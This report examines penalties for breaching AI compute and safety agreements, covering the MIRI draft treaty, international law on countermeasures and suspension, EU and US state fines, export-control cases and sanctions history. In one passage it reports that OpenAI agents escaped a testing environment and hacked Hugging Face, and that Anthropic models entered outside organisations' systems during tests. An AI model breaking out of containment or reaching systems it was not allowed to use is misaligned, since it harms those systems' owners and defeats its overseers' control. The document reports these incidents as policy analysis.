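# Penalties and sanctions for breaking agreements on AI compute and safety

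## AI agreements, breaches and the legal kinds of response

In agreements on AI compute and safety, governments or companies accept limits on how they develop artificial intelligence. Some agreements cap the computing power used to train a system, and others call for tests, reports or safeguards. A breach is any failure, accidental or deliberate, to meet a duty under such an agreement. A penalty is a harm or loss that a government, court or international body imposes on a party for a breach. Penalties range from fines on companies to trade restrictions on whole countries and, in the most extreme case, attacks on data centres. As of late November 2026, no binding international limit on AI compute appears to be in force, so the evidence on penalties comes from draft treaties, domestic law and the record of older agreements on weapons, trade and the environment.

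### Counting a training run

Compute means the computing power that trains and runs AI systems, and specialised chips supply most of it. Its unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one arithmetic operation by a computer. Training adjusts a model's parameters (the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output) a very large number of times, and each adjustment takes a predictable number of operations. The size of a training run can be estimated by multiplying the number of chips, the speed of each chip, the share of that speed the run actually reaches (its utilisation), and the run's duration.

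Inspections depend on the fact that training a leading AI model currently takes thousands of expensive chips, which very few firms can make. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) bases its proposed treaty on this fact. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that opposes building superhuman AI with present methods. Chip production is concentrated in a few firms: Nvidia designs the vast majority of the chips, Taiwan's TSMC has around 90 per cent of the market for the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the lithography machines that print them. Large data centres also draw a lot of electricity. Training needs much faster links between chips than inference (running a finished model), so inspectors can learn something about what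 a site is for from its cabling.

The FLOP count is only a proxy for danger. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can predict that reliably before training it. They cite an estimate that, as algorithms improve, the FLOP needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a ceiling left unchanged for three years would allow models as capable as those that had once needed 27 times as much compute. Their draft therefore restricts research into better algorithms as well as the size of training runs.

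### Treaties, pledges and licences

A treaty binds only the states that join it, so if a company trains too large a model, the government that permitted the run has broken the treaty, not the company. Under Article IV of the MIRI draft, each state promises not to conduct oversized training runs or allow anyone in its jurisdiction to conduct them. To keep that promise, the state has to pass a law, and the company's duty comes from that law or from a licence issued under it. Article IX goes further for research, requiring every state to have domestic penalties severe enough to deter people and organisations from carrying out restricted work.

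Licence duties also exist without a treaty. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip Chinese buyers can get under an American licence (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). An exporter that ships them a more advanced chip breaks American law, whatever Washington and Beijing have agreed. A company's pledge is weaker than a treaty or a licence duty. The White House Accord, which six technology firms signed in September 2026, creates no legal duty on its own.

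A single oversized training run could breach a treaty, a licence and a pledge at once. The other states in the treaty would respond to the treaty breach, a regulator or court to the licence breach, and perhaps only customers and newspapers to the broken pledge.

### The duties in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues drafted their agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. The two countries would form an Executive Council that acts by consensus, and a Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work. Article I prohibits parties from developing or seeking to develop artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No one knows which training run would produce such a system, so the draft bases its practical obligations on numerical thresholds.

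Training runs below 10²² FLOP are free of oversight. Above that mark, the Monitored Threshold, a state must report the run before it begins, give the technical body access to the code and data, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the Strict Threshold, the draft bans training outright. A lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, the further training of an existing model. Scher and colleagues set this ceiling lower because by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and the developers of many had published the weights. A treaty cannot recall those weights, so the ceiling limits how much further anyone can train the models.

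Companies already train models above these ceilings. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and according to MIRI's *Summary*, about 30 models were above 10²⁵ FLOP as of 2025. A developer cannot get under a ceiling by using a lower-precision number format, because the draft counts the higher of the 16-bit equivalent and the raw total of operations.

The treaty measures chips in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of an Nvidia H100, which performs 990 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) per second at 16-bit precision. Any linked or co-located set of more than 16 H100-equivalents is a covered cluster, and a state may keep one only in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running continuously under optimistic assumptions, they would need a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, which is why Scher and colleagues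 exempt smaller sets. States have 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to move their clusters to declared sites and file a register of them, with locations and serial numbers. They must then update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

The remaining articles are mostly about verification. Article VI requires monitoring of chip factories, and Article VII lets inspectors use cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared workloads to check what the chips are doing. Article VIII restricts research that would make training much cheaper or easier to hide, and Article IX provides for interviews with researchers. Under Article X, states may monitor each other with satellites and other intelligence, must protect whistleblowers, and may request a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspect site. The host must grant access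 within 24 hours. But the Executive Council must approve each challenge by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having both countries run independent verification.

A state can withdraw from the agreement. MIRI describes a 12-month notice period, during which the departing state must cooperate with steps to keep it from retaining the means to build superintelligence. Withdrawal on those terms is not a breach, even if it alarms the other parties.

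### Ranking the breaches

The draft does not rank breaches by seriousness. A workable ranking has to weigh how close a breach brings a dangerous AI system and how much it keeps other parties from seeing what the violator is doing. The list below uses those criteria to rank breaches in rough order, from least to most serious.

| Breach | Duty in the MIRI draft | How it happens by mistake | How it happens on purpose |
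|---|---|---|---|
| Late report | Register within 120 days, updates at least every 90 | An office misses a date | A state stalls while it moves chips |
| False report | Accurate register; code, data and estimated FLOP before a monitored run | A clerk copies wrong serial numbers | A state understates the size of a planned run |
| Undeclared cluster | Every set above 16 H100-equivalents in a declared site | A laboratory joins small sets and passes 16 unawares | A state leaves a site off the register, or rotates chips between sites |
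| Refused inspection | Access within 24 hours of the Council's call | Local guards turn the team away | The government keeps the site shut |
| Prohibited training run | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP, no post-training above 10²³ | A run overshoots its estimate | A state trains past the ceiling in secret |

The table ranks refusing access to a site above hiding chips because a government rarely refuses by accident for more than a day or so, and because refusal leaves other states to assume the worst about what is inside. This order is debatable, since a hall of 10,000 hidden chips is plainly more dangerous than a refusal at a site with 20. Within each row, the severity of a breach also depends on its size.

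Under international law, states are generally responsible for breaching a treaty even if they did not mean to, though the reason for the breach ought to affect the response. The best evidence of intention is usually what the state does next. Article IV requires a state that discovers an oversized run to report and halt it, and a government that does so within hours appears to have made a mistake. Concealment suggests the breach was deliberate. Articles V and X also forbid concealment separately, so a state that hides a cluster commits one breach by having it and another by hiding it.

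Under Article II, any unauthorised development beyond the limits of Article IV "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The other parties therefore do not have to prove the engineers' intent while a training run is under way, which is sensible if the purpose is to stop the run. The presumption is much too blunt as a basis for punishment afterwards, because it treats a laboratory that miscalculated by ten per cent the same as a secret state programme. It would be easier to defend if it applied only to the decision to halt a run.

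### A hidden cluster

Take a state that has joined a treaty on the MIRI model. It keeps 10,000 H100-equivalents off its register and uses them for a training run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the Strict Threshold. The cluster is 625 times the size at which the duty to declare begins, and at the 2025 price it would cost a little over $300 million. At 990 TFLOP/s per chip and an assumed utilisation of 40 per cent, the arithmetic is:

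10,000 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.4 = 3.96 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second

2 × 10²⁴ ÷ 3.96 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 505,000 seconds ≈ 5.8 days

So the run takes just under six days. At 30 per cent utilisation it would take nearly eight days, and at 50 per cent a little under five. Calculating in an 8-bit format, which the H100 handles about twice as fast, would cut the six-day estimate to around three.

The effect of a response depends on its timing. The run passes 10²² FLOP after about 42 minutes and 10²⁴ after about 70 hours. Inspectors arriving on the second day would find an undeclared cluster and an unreported run, but not yet a run over the ceiling. The draft's dispute procedure gives an accused state five days to explain itself, which is most of the time the training needs. Once the run is over, the state has a model whose weights it can copy to another site. A penalty can then no longer prevent the breach, but only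 make the state stop, give up what it gained, or be less willing to commit another breach.

Finding the site in time would not be easy either. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably track data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, so this site is near the limit of what they expect anyone to detect from outside.

### What an export stop is in law

Suppose another party to the treaty makes the chips that the hiding state buys. After its intelligence service finds the cluster, the exporter stops all chip sales to that state. In everyday language this is a sanction, meaning a penalty that restricts trade, finance, travel or access to technology. Calling it a sanction doesn't settle its legal basis, which depends on what the exporter had promised and who gave the order.

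If the exporter never promised to supply chips, stopping exports is retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act. Other examples are recalling an ambassador and ending voluntary aid. Because retorsion breaks no duty, a state can use it even if the other side has not breached an agreement. An export stop under the MIRI draft would probably qualify. Under Article VI, the technical body must presume that chip sales between parties should be approved, but no party is obliged to sell. The hiding state could still complain of losing something it joined for, because Scher and colleagues describe access to chips as a reward for membership.

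If the exporter had signed a ten-year supply treaty, stopping shipments would break it, and the exporter would need a legal excuse. It could justify the stop as a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that a wronged state may take, within limits, to make the wrongdoer comply. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body of legal experts, set out the conditions in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The wronged state must call on the other to comply. It must also give notice and offer to negotiate, though it can take urgent steps to protect its rights before doing so. It may not use force, should choose a reversible measure as far as possible, and must stop once the wrongdoer complies. Separate limits apply to the size of the measure. An export stop fits these conditions well because shipments can resume the day the hiding state opens its site.

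Normally only an injured state may take countermeasures, and it is not obvious which states are injured by a training run inside another country. Under the Commission's articles, a breach injures all the other parties to a treaty if it is of a kind that radically changes their position. Disarmament is the usual example and a cap on compute is plausibly another, so every other party could probably claim to be injured if one state broke the cap.

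Suspension applies to the broken treaty itself. Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows it after a material breach, meaning repudiation of the treaty or violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose. A secret run at twice the ceiling would almost certainly meet that test, but a late register would be very unlikely to. In a treaty with many members, one state acting alone must show that the breach specially affected it, or that the treaty is of the interlocking kind just described. The export stop would count as suspension only if the AI treaty itself gave the right to chips. The Convention also provides for written notice and normally three months for objections, except in cases of special urgency, and there is a strong case for treating a six-day run as urgent.

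An exporter that suspended the whole treaty towards the hiding state would also free itself from the cap on training, and two states would then probably be racing instead of one. Article 60 permits partial suspension, so the sensible course is to suspend only the hiding state's benefits, such as supply, and leave the cap in place.

The United Nations Security Council could order the stop instead. It would first have to find a threat to the peace, and could then use Article 41 of the UN Charter, which covers measures short of armed force, including a full or partial break in economic relations. The order would need nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States, so it is unlikely to be used against a state hiding a breach if that state or a friendly one holds a veto. The order would bind every UN member and override the supply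 treaty, so even exporters with no dispute of their own would have to stop.

A domestic fine falls on the chip company, not the hiding state. If the exporter's government makes the shipments illegal and a company ships anyway, a regulator or court can fine the company. One state's courts generally cannot fine another state.

Self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter does not apply to the export stop, because it permits force in response to an armed attack and withholding goods is not force. Scher and colleagues rely on Article 51 for what they call Protective Actions, meaning sabotage, seizure or force against a prohibited project. That argument is open to serious objection because, on the usual reading, a training run is not an armed attack.

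### What states have agreed so far

The closest thing to a current agreement between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, is a formal dialogue on AI governance. China confirmed the plan for the dialogue after President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. The two governments added details at a summit in Washington in September. According to the White House account in Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, these included a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI, with the next meeting by November, and a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. The Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed both, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Beijing also wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, its spokesman said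 in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

There has been little progress since then. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that by 11 November Bessent had said work on the dialogue had begun and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. It is unclear whether they have held the formal session planned for November. Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed, according to Bessent in The Straits Times, that no major military operation should start without human involvement. The Chinese version, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) relayed from the state news agency Xinhua, refers more loosely to keeping AI under human control. The next day Trump announced "joint guardrails"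 on AI but did not say what they would contain or when they would apply, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted. None of these accounts includes a compute threshold, a right of inspection or a penalty.

The United States is already withholding chips from China. On 16 November its Commerce Department again tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres, and the friction hung over the Shenzhen meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. These controls are not a penalty, because China had no compute agreement to break, though they resemble the export stop in the example. They also make any future treaty harder to enforce, because a supplier that already withholds its best chips out of rivalry has fewer left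 to withhold after a breach, unless the treaty first restores some of the trade.

The first duty that someone could break might appear in the incident channel. For now, nobody could confidently say that a government had misused the channel because, as Berkowitz pointed out, it is unclear which incidents would call for a warning. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship allows, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the two governments would have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Before that, he said, each would need a domestic system that requires its major AI companies to report serious incidents to the government.

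## Fines and other penalties on companies

Europe and some American states already have laws that require large AI developers to report serious incidents and fine those that do not, which is part of what Triolo asked for. None of these laws caps training compute, but a country writing domestic penalties for a compute treaty would probably start from them.

### What the EU can impose

Article 99 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which covers AI systems in general, sets maximum fines that vary by duty. A company that sells or uses a prohibited kind of system can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Since 2 December 2026 the prohibited kinds have included "nudification" apps, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Most other breaches carry fines of up to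 €15 million or 3 per cent, and misleading the authorities carries up to €7.5 million or 1 per cent. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower figure in each case.

The European Commission's *Article 101* text caps fines on developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies once turnover passes €500 million. The Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, withholds or falsifies information, refuses access for an evaluation, or ignores a measure the Commission has requested. A developer that exceeded a limit despite taking proper care should therefore escape a fine, although its government might still have breached a treaty.

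The Commission must weigh the nature, gravity and duration of the breach when it sets a fine, and take account of commitments the developer made under a code of practice. Article 99 has a longer list of factors, including the size of the firm, what it gained, whether it reported itself and what it did to limit the harm. Neither article sets a higher maximum for a second offence. The developer can respond to the Commission's preliminary findings before any decision, and the EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

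Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can also "request" that a developer restrict a model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses can be fined, but one that earned far more from the model than the fine would cost might refuse and pay, at least the first time. A developer that withdraws a model from the market can also keep using it internally.

### The first European investigations

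The Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. The AI Office asked leading developers about security, outside testing and the monitoring of their models. It also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

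The most serious inquiry concerns two sets of incidents from the summer. OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's models got into the systems of three outside organisations during tests. According to a Euronews report relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. In November the Commission asked more questions, including how many incidents there had been and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.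 It does not appear to have fined any model developer so far.

The AI Act may not allow fines for these incidents. It exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market, and Constantin wrote that lawyers had told reporters this exemption covers the escapes. Bloomberg's sources offered another reading, in which the incidents count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the lawyers are right, a company could train an enormous model and keep it in-house without facing the Act's fines, which is the conduct a compute cap is meant to prevent.

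Verification is also a weak point. Uuk summarised an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the EU to use its full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market. The signatories added that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check these claims, including those about compute. Without that capacity, the fine for a false declaration would mostly catch careless companies.

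### California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the ceiling in the MIRI draft. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this total includes any later fine-tuning, and the heaviest duties fall on developers with revenues above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and be truthful about whether they do. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days and disclose any imminent risk of death or serious injury within 24 hours.

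Breaching any of these duties carries a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, according to Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026). The maximum does not increase for repeat violations. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, penalizes nearly the same conduct. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* gives its maximum as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Developers that fail to file required disclosures also owe $1,000 a day, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*.

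Both legislatures began with much higher penalties. SB 53 earlier had a maximum of $10 million, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. In New York, a bill on the State Senate's website repealed and replaced the first version of the RAISE Act. AI Law Wiki lists the original penalties as $10 million and $30 million.

An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, may be the better model for a compute agreement because it tied the penalty to the cost of the compute used in training. The maximum was 10 per cent of that cost for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A developer that had spent $500 million on compute would have risked $50 million and then $150 million. Under this formula, a small firm that trains a huge model can face a large penalty even if its turnover is low.

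The table applies the current maximums to a company with $50 billion in annual turnover.

| Maximum penalty | Amount | Share of turnover | Time the company takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, prohibited practice | $3.5 billion | 7% | 26 days |
| EU, general-purpose model | $1.5 billion | 3% | 11 days |
| New York, each later violation | $3 million | 0.006% | 32 minutes |
| New York, first violation; California, any violation | $1 million | 0.002% | 11 minutes |

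The American maximums apply per violation, so ten unreported incidents could cost $10 million in California, still only 0.02 per cent of turnover. European regulators seldom impose fines close to the maximum. The EU's data protection law allows fines of up to 4 per cent of turnover, but the largest so far, which Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta in 2023, was €1.2 billion, or roughly 1 per cent of the company's turnover.

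### Chips and the software that designs them

Companies have paid penalties for violating export controls. Under the US Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can impose a civil fine of about $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher, without proving that the exporter meant to break the law. Wilful violations are crimes, punishable by fines of up to $1 million each and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

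Cadence Design Systems, a Californian company that makes software and hardware for designing chips, agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls. It had sold design tools to China's National University of Defense Technology, a military university. The Commerce Department had put the university on its restricted list in 2015 over supercomputers that the department linked to nuclear weapons work. Staff at Cadence's Chinese subsidiary dealt with the university under another name. The sales came to about $45 million. Cadence agreed to pay the Justice and Commerce departments a combined total of a little over $140 million, after each department credited part of the company's payment to the other. That was about three times the sales and about 3 per cent of the company's 2024 revenue.

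Applied Materials, which makes machines for chip factories, settled a civil case in February 2026 for about $252 million. According to the Commerce Department, it had shipped ion implanters, which alter the electrical properties of silicon, to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC without the necessary licences, sending them through its South Korean subsidiary for assembly. The penalty was twice the equipment's value of about $126 million, the maximum allowed. It was less than 1 per cent of the company's annual revenue of about $28 billion.

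The advantage of a penalty based on the transaction is that the seller loses the full price of the goods and an equal amount on top. This kind of penalty suits illegal chip sales much better than illegal training runs, because a training run has no sale price and its value to the developer may not be clear for years.

The Commerce Department can also deny a company its export privileges, which bars others from supplying it with goods or technology covered by American export rules. In 2017 the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE pleaded guilty to illegal sales to Iran, and the department suspended a seven-year denial order on condition of good conduct. In April 2018 officials concluded that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees involved, and they activated the order. ZTE relied on American chips, and within about a month it announced that it had stopped its main operations. The department lifted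 the order in July, after President Trump had taken up the company's case with Xi Jinping. ZTE paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and replaced its board. The government may have lifted the order so soon because it was severe enough to shut down a large firm.

### The White House Accord

The accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with Trump on 29 September 2026 has no stated penalty. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

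The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, might be able to act on a broken promise. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive practices. The FTC has long considered a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, and it has applied that test to many companies that broke their own privacy policies. If a signatory tells customers that an outside auditor has reviewed its safety controls when none has, that looks like a fairly ordinary deception case. If the company lets its board committee lapse and says nothing, the case is much weaker, since the FTC would have to show that customers had relied on the committee or would have cared about it. A vague promise of "internal controls" would be harder still to enforce.

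A first deception would probably not bring a large fine. The FTC normally obtains an order telling the company to stop, often with 20 years of supervision, and no civil penalty. In 2021 the Supreme Court also ended the agency's main way of recovering money directly through the courts, although a slower one remains for dishonest or fraudulent conduct. Violating an FTC order can cost a company about $53,000 per violation, and violations add up quickly when it has millions of users. Facebook paid nothing when it settled with the FTC over privacy in 2011, but it paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking the resulting order. That was about 9 per cent of its annual revenue, well above the European maximum for model developers.

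California's SB 53 penalises a large developer that fails to comply with its own published framework. A signatory that copied the accord's promise of an external auditor into that framework would therefore make the promise a legal duty, with a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking it. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can similarly accept a developer's offer to reduce a systemic risk and make that offer binding by decision.

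Critics of voluntary pledges argue that companies keep the ones that require little of them, and some evidence supports this. Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on promises they had made in 2023. The average score was a little over 50 per cent, and the average for protecting model weights from theft was 17 per cent. The scoring relied on public information, so a company with good but undisclosed security would have scored badly, although a promise is of limited use to outsiders who can't check it.

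One argument for pledges is speed. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 and could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until 2026, whereas six companies could sign the accord in an afternoon. Pledges can also help prepare for later laws. The California legislature noted in SB 53 (text in AGORA) that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently enough. It then made the practice compulsory. This seems to me the best argument for the accord, though it depends on a legislature passing such a law.

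### When a fine becomes a price

The classic evidence that a fine can backfire comes from day-care centres in Haifa. In *A Fine Is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) counted the parents who collected their children late at ten centres over 20 weeks. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then a little under $3, for arriving more than ten minutes late. Over the next few weeks, lateness at these centres rose to about twice its earlier level, with no such change at the four centres without a fine. The six centres dropped the fine in the seventeenth week, but parents kept arriving late at the higher rate.

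One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine turned her time into something they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggested that parents had not known how the centre would respond to lateness, and they learned from the fine that the worst response was mild.

The experiment is weaker evidence about AI companies than people sometimes claim. It covered ten centres in one city, and the fine was under 1 per cent of the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels. Nobody involved thought that a large enough fine would fail. A company with a legal department also probably has less guilt for a fine to remove than a parent does. The point about information applies better to AI companies. SB 53 sets a maximum penalty for a developer that breaks its own safety framework, whereas before, the developer could only guess at the consequences under Californian law.

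*Prices and Sanctions* (1984), by the legal economist Robert Cooter, distinguishes a price, which people pay to do something permitted, from a sanction, which they suffer for doing something forbidden. A fine begins to work as a price when the company can predict it, gains more than it pays, and may carry on afterwards. Suppose the company with $50 billion in turnover expects a new model to bring in a tenth of that. If following a safety rule delays the launch by a week, the company forgoes about $96 million in sales. A $1 million penalty is trivial beside that, even if detection is certain. The European maximum of $1.5 billion equals nearly 16 weeks of such sales, so it would make most delays worth accepting, though perhaps not one of six months. These figures are for sales rather than profits, and a delay postpones some sales instead of losing them, so the company would gain less than this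 by breaking the rule.

Daily penalties make it harder for a company to pay one fine and continue the breach. Under the amended AI Act, the AI Office can impose periodic penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover on companies that build AI systems on their own models. For the company in the example, the maximum would be almost $7 million a day for as long as the breach lasted.

### Orders, licences and personal liability

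A fine always leaves the company with what it trained. In the hidden-cluster example, the run took under six days, and no regulator could investigate, hear the company and set a fine in that time. An order to stop training can end the breach itself if it arrives before the run finishes. The penalty clauses in California and New York provide only for monetary penalties. Article 93 might support a stop order in Europe, but whether it applies to a model still in training depends on the disputed research exemption. A compute agreement should therefore require each member to give a regulator explicit power to halt a run before hearing the company's objections, with a quick appeal to a court.

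Once training is over, a regulator could order the company to delete the model. The FTC has done this on a small scale. In 2021 it accused Everalbum, a photo storage company, of misleading users about facial recognition, and required the company to destroy the algorithms it had developed with their photos. Deletion removes the gain from the breach, which a fine may not, but it works only if the regulator can find every copy of the weights.

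For a company that needs a licence to operate, losing it is a harsher penalty than a fine. If a developer needed approval for every run above 10²² FLOP, as in the MIRI draft, a regulator could refuse all further runs for a year. A leading developer would then fall a year behind its competitors, which would hurt it more than any likely fine. But as the ZTE case showed, governments come under pressure to withdraw a penalty that threatens to destroy an important employer or supplier, and a company that expects this will take the threat less seriously. A suspension that applied only to new training and left existing services running would be easier to maintain.

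Shareholders pay a company's fine, often after the executives who made the decision have left. Personal liability penalises those executives directly. The Californian and New York penalties apply only to the developer, while export-control law also allows prosecutors to charge individuals. Under the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, chief executives and finance chiefs must certify their company's accounts, and one who wilfully certifies a false report risks up to 20 years in prison. An AI law could similarly require a named executive to certify the FLOP count of each large run.

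People who fear prison may hide mistakes that regulators need to hear about early. Criminal liability should therefore require knowledge or intention, and promptly reporting that a limit was exceeded by accident should be a defence. With those restrictions, criminal liability would still cover deliberate false reports, for which a fine on a company with $50 billion in turnover is least adequate.

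## Comprehensive and targeted measures

Governments generally cannot fine one another, so they mostly penalise each other by withholding things they control, such as goods, loans, visas and rented computing power. A comprehensive measure covers a whole country or nearly all its trade, while a targeted measure covers named people, firms, facilities or goods. United Nations University's *UN Targeted Sanctions* (2017) also counts a measure against one sector of an economy as targeted. That puts a ban on selling chips to an entire country in the same category as a travel ban on one official, so it is more useful to treat breadth as a scale rather than as two categories.

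### From a whole economy to a single chip

The table applies six breadths of sanctions to the hidden-cluster case, in which a state secretly runs 10,000 H100-equivalents for just under six days. The timings are rough estimates that assume the state owns the chips and keeps them on its own territory.

| Breadth | Measure | What it would stop | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | Ban on nearly all trade and finance | Export income and most imports | Months to years |
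| Sector | No chips, chip-making tools or foreign cloud services | Growth of the cluster, and any computing rented abroad | Hours for rented computing, years for the cluster |
| Firm or agency | Ban on dealing with the laboratory | Its foreign purchases, software support and bank accounts | Days to weeks, until it finds a front company |
| Data centre | No goods or services to the site | Repairs, and electricity if it comes from abroad | Minutes for foreign electricity, otherwise months |
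| Person | Travel bans and asset freezes on officials and engineers | Their travel and access to foreign money | The same day, but with no direct effect on the run |
| Single chip | An operating licence that lapses | The training run itself | When the current licence runs out |

Most of these measures would not affect the run, because a data centre that already has its chips needs little from abroad. It does need replacements for chips that break. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported roughly 200 faults in chips or their memory over 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. At that rate, the hidden cluster would have fewer than 20 such faults during its run and fewer than 1,000 in a year. Even if every fault destroyed a chip, a ban on new chips would shrink the cluster by less than a tenth a year.

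Electricity isn't much of a weak point either. With cooling, 10,000 H100s draw about 14 megawatts, which half a dozen large diesel generators could supply. The state would be far more exposed if it had rented its chips from a foreign cloud company, which could close the account in minutes.

An export stop can delay the next, larger run. The same cluster would need about 292 days to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold at which California's SB 53 begins to apply. With ten times as many chips, it would need about 29 days. By refusing to sell the extra chips, exporters would give other governments about nine more months to negotiate, inspect or prepare stronger measures.

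In the MIRI draft, enforcement starts with diplomacy and economic sanctions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving AI chips in existence may make the breakout time (how long a state needs to build a dangerous system once it decides to break the agreement) too short for others to react. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give even slow sanctions time to work. The draft allows the chips to remain because they have many harmless uses, but as a result, ordinary sanctions will probably come after the first forbidden run.

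### Why the Security Council gave up total embargoes

On 6 August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the UN Security Council banned almost all trade and financial dealings with Iraq. It exempted medicine and, in humanitarian circumstances, food. But Iraq stayed in Kuwait until an American-led coalition drove its army out in early 1991. The Council then kept the embargo to make Iraq give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes.

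Iraq's income per head fell from nearly $1,400 in 1990 to under $250 in 1995 under the embargo, though the war accounts for part of that. Saddam Hussein's government could protect its supporters from the shortages, while ordinary Iraqis went without clean water and medical supplies. Researchers still dispute how many people died as a result. In 1996 Iraq and the UN agreed terms for selling oil to buy food. The money was held in escrow, and a UN committee checked most purchases. The first food arrived in March 1997, more than six years after the embargo began.

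In May 2002 the Council reversed the default, so that officials would approve civilian goods automatically unless they appeared on a list of items with possible military uses. So the embargo had largely become a targeted measure on technology by the time the Council ended it in 2003, after the American-led invasion.

Other governments had by then reached the same conclusion. Between 1998 and 2003 Switzerland, Germany and Sweden sponsored a series of expert meetings on how to freeze assets, write travel bans and enforce arms embargoes. Since the mid-1990s the Council has mostly used these measures, along with bans on particular commodities such as diamonds.

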